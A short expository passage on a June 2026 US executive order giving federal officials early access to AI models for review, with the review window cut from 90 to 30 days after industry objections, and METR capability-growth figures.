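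The government still needed the information, and Trump's June 2026 order sought it through early access to models. An earlier version would have given federal officials 90 days to review a model, according to a podcast by The CyberWire (2026), but industry representatives objected, and the final order allowed at most 30. At METR's latest rate, AI capability grows by about a fifth in 30 days and by four-fifths in 90, so companies had their own reasons to want a short review.
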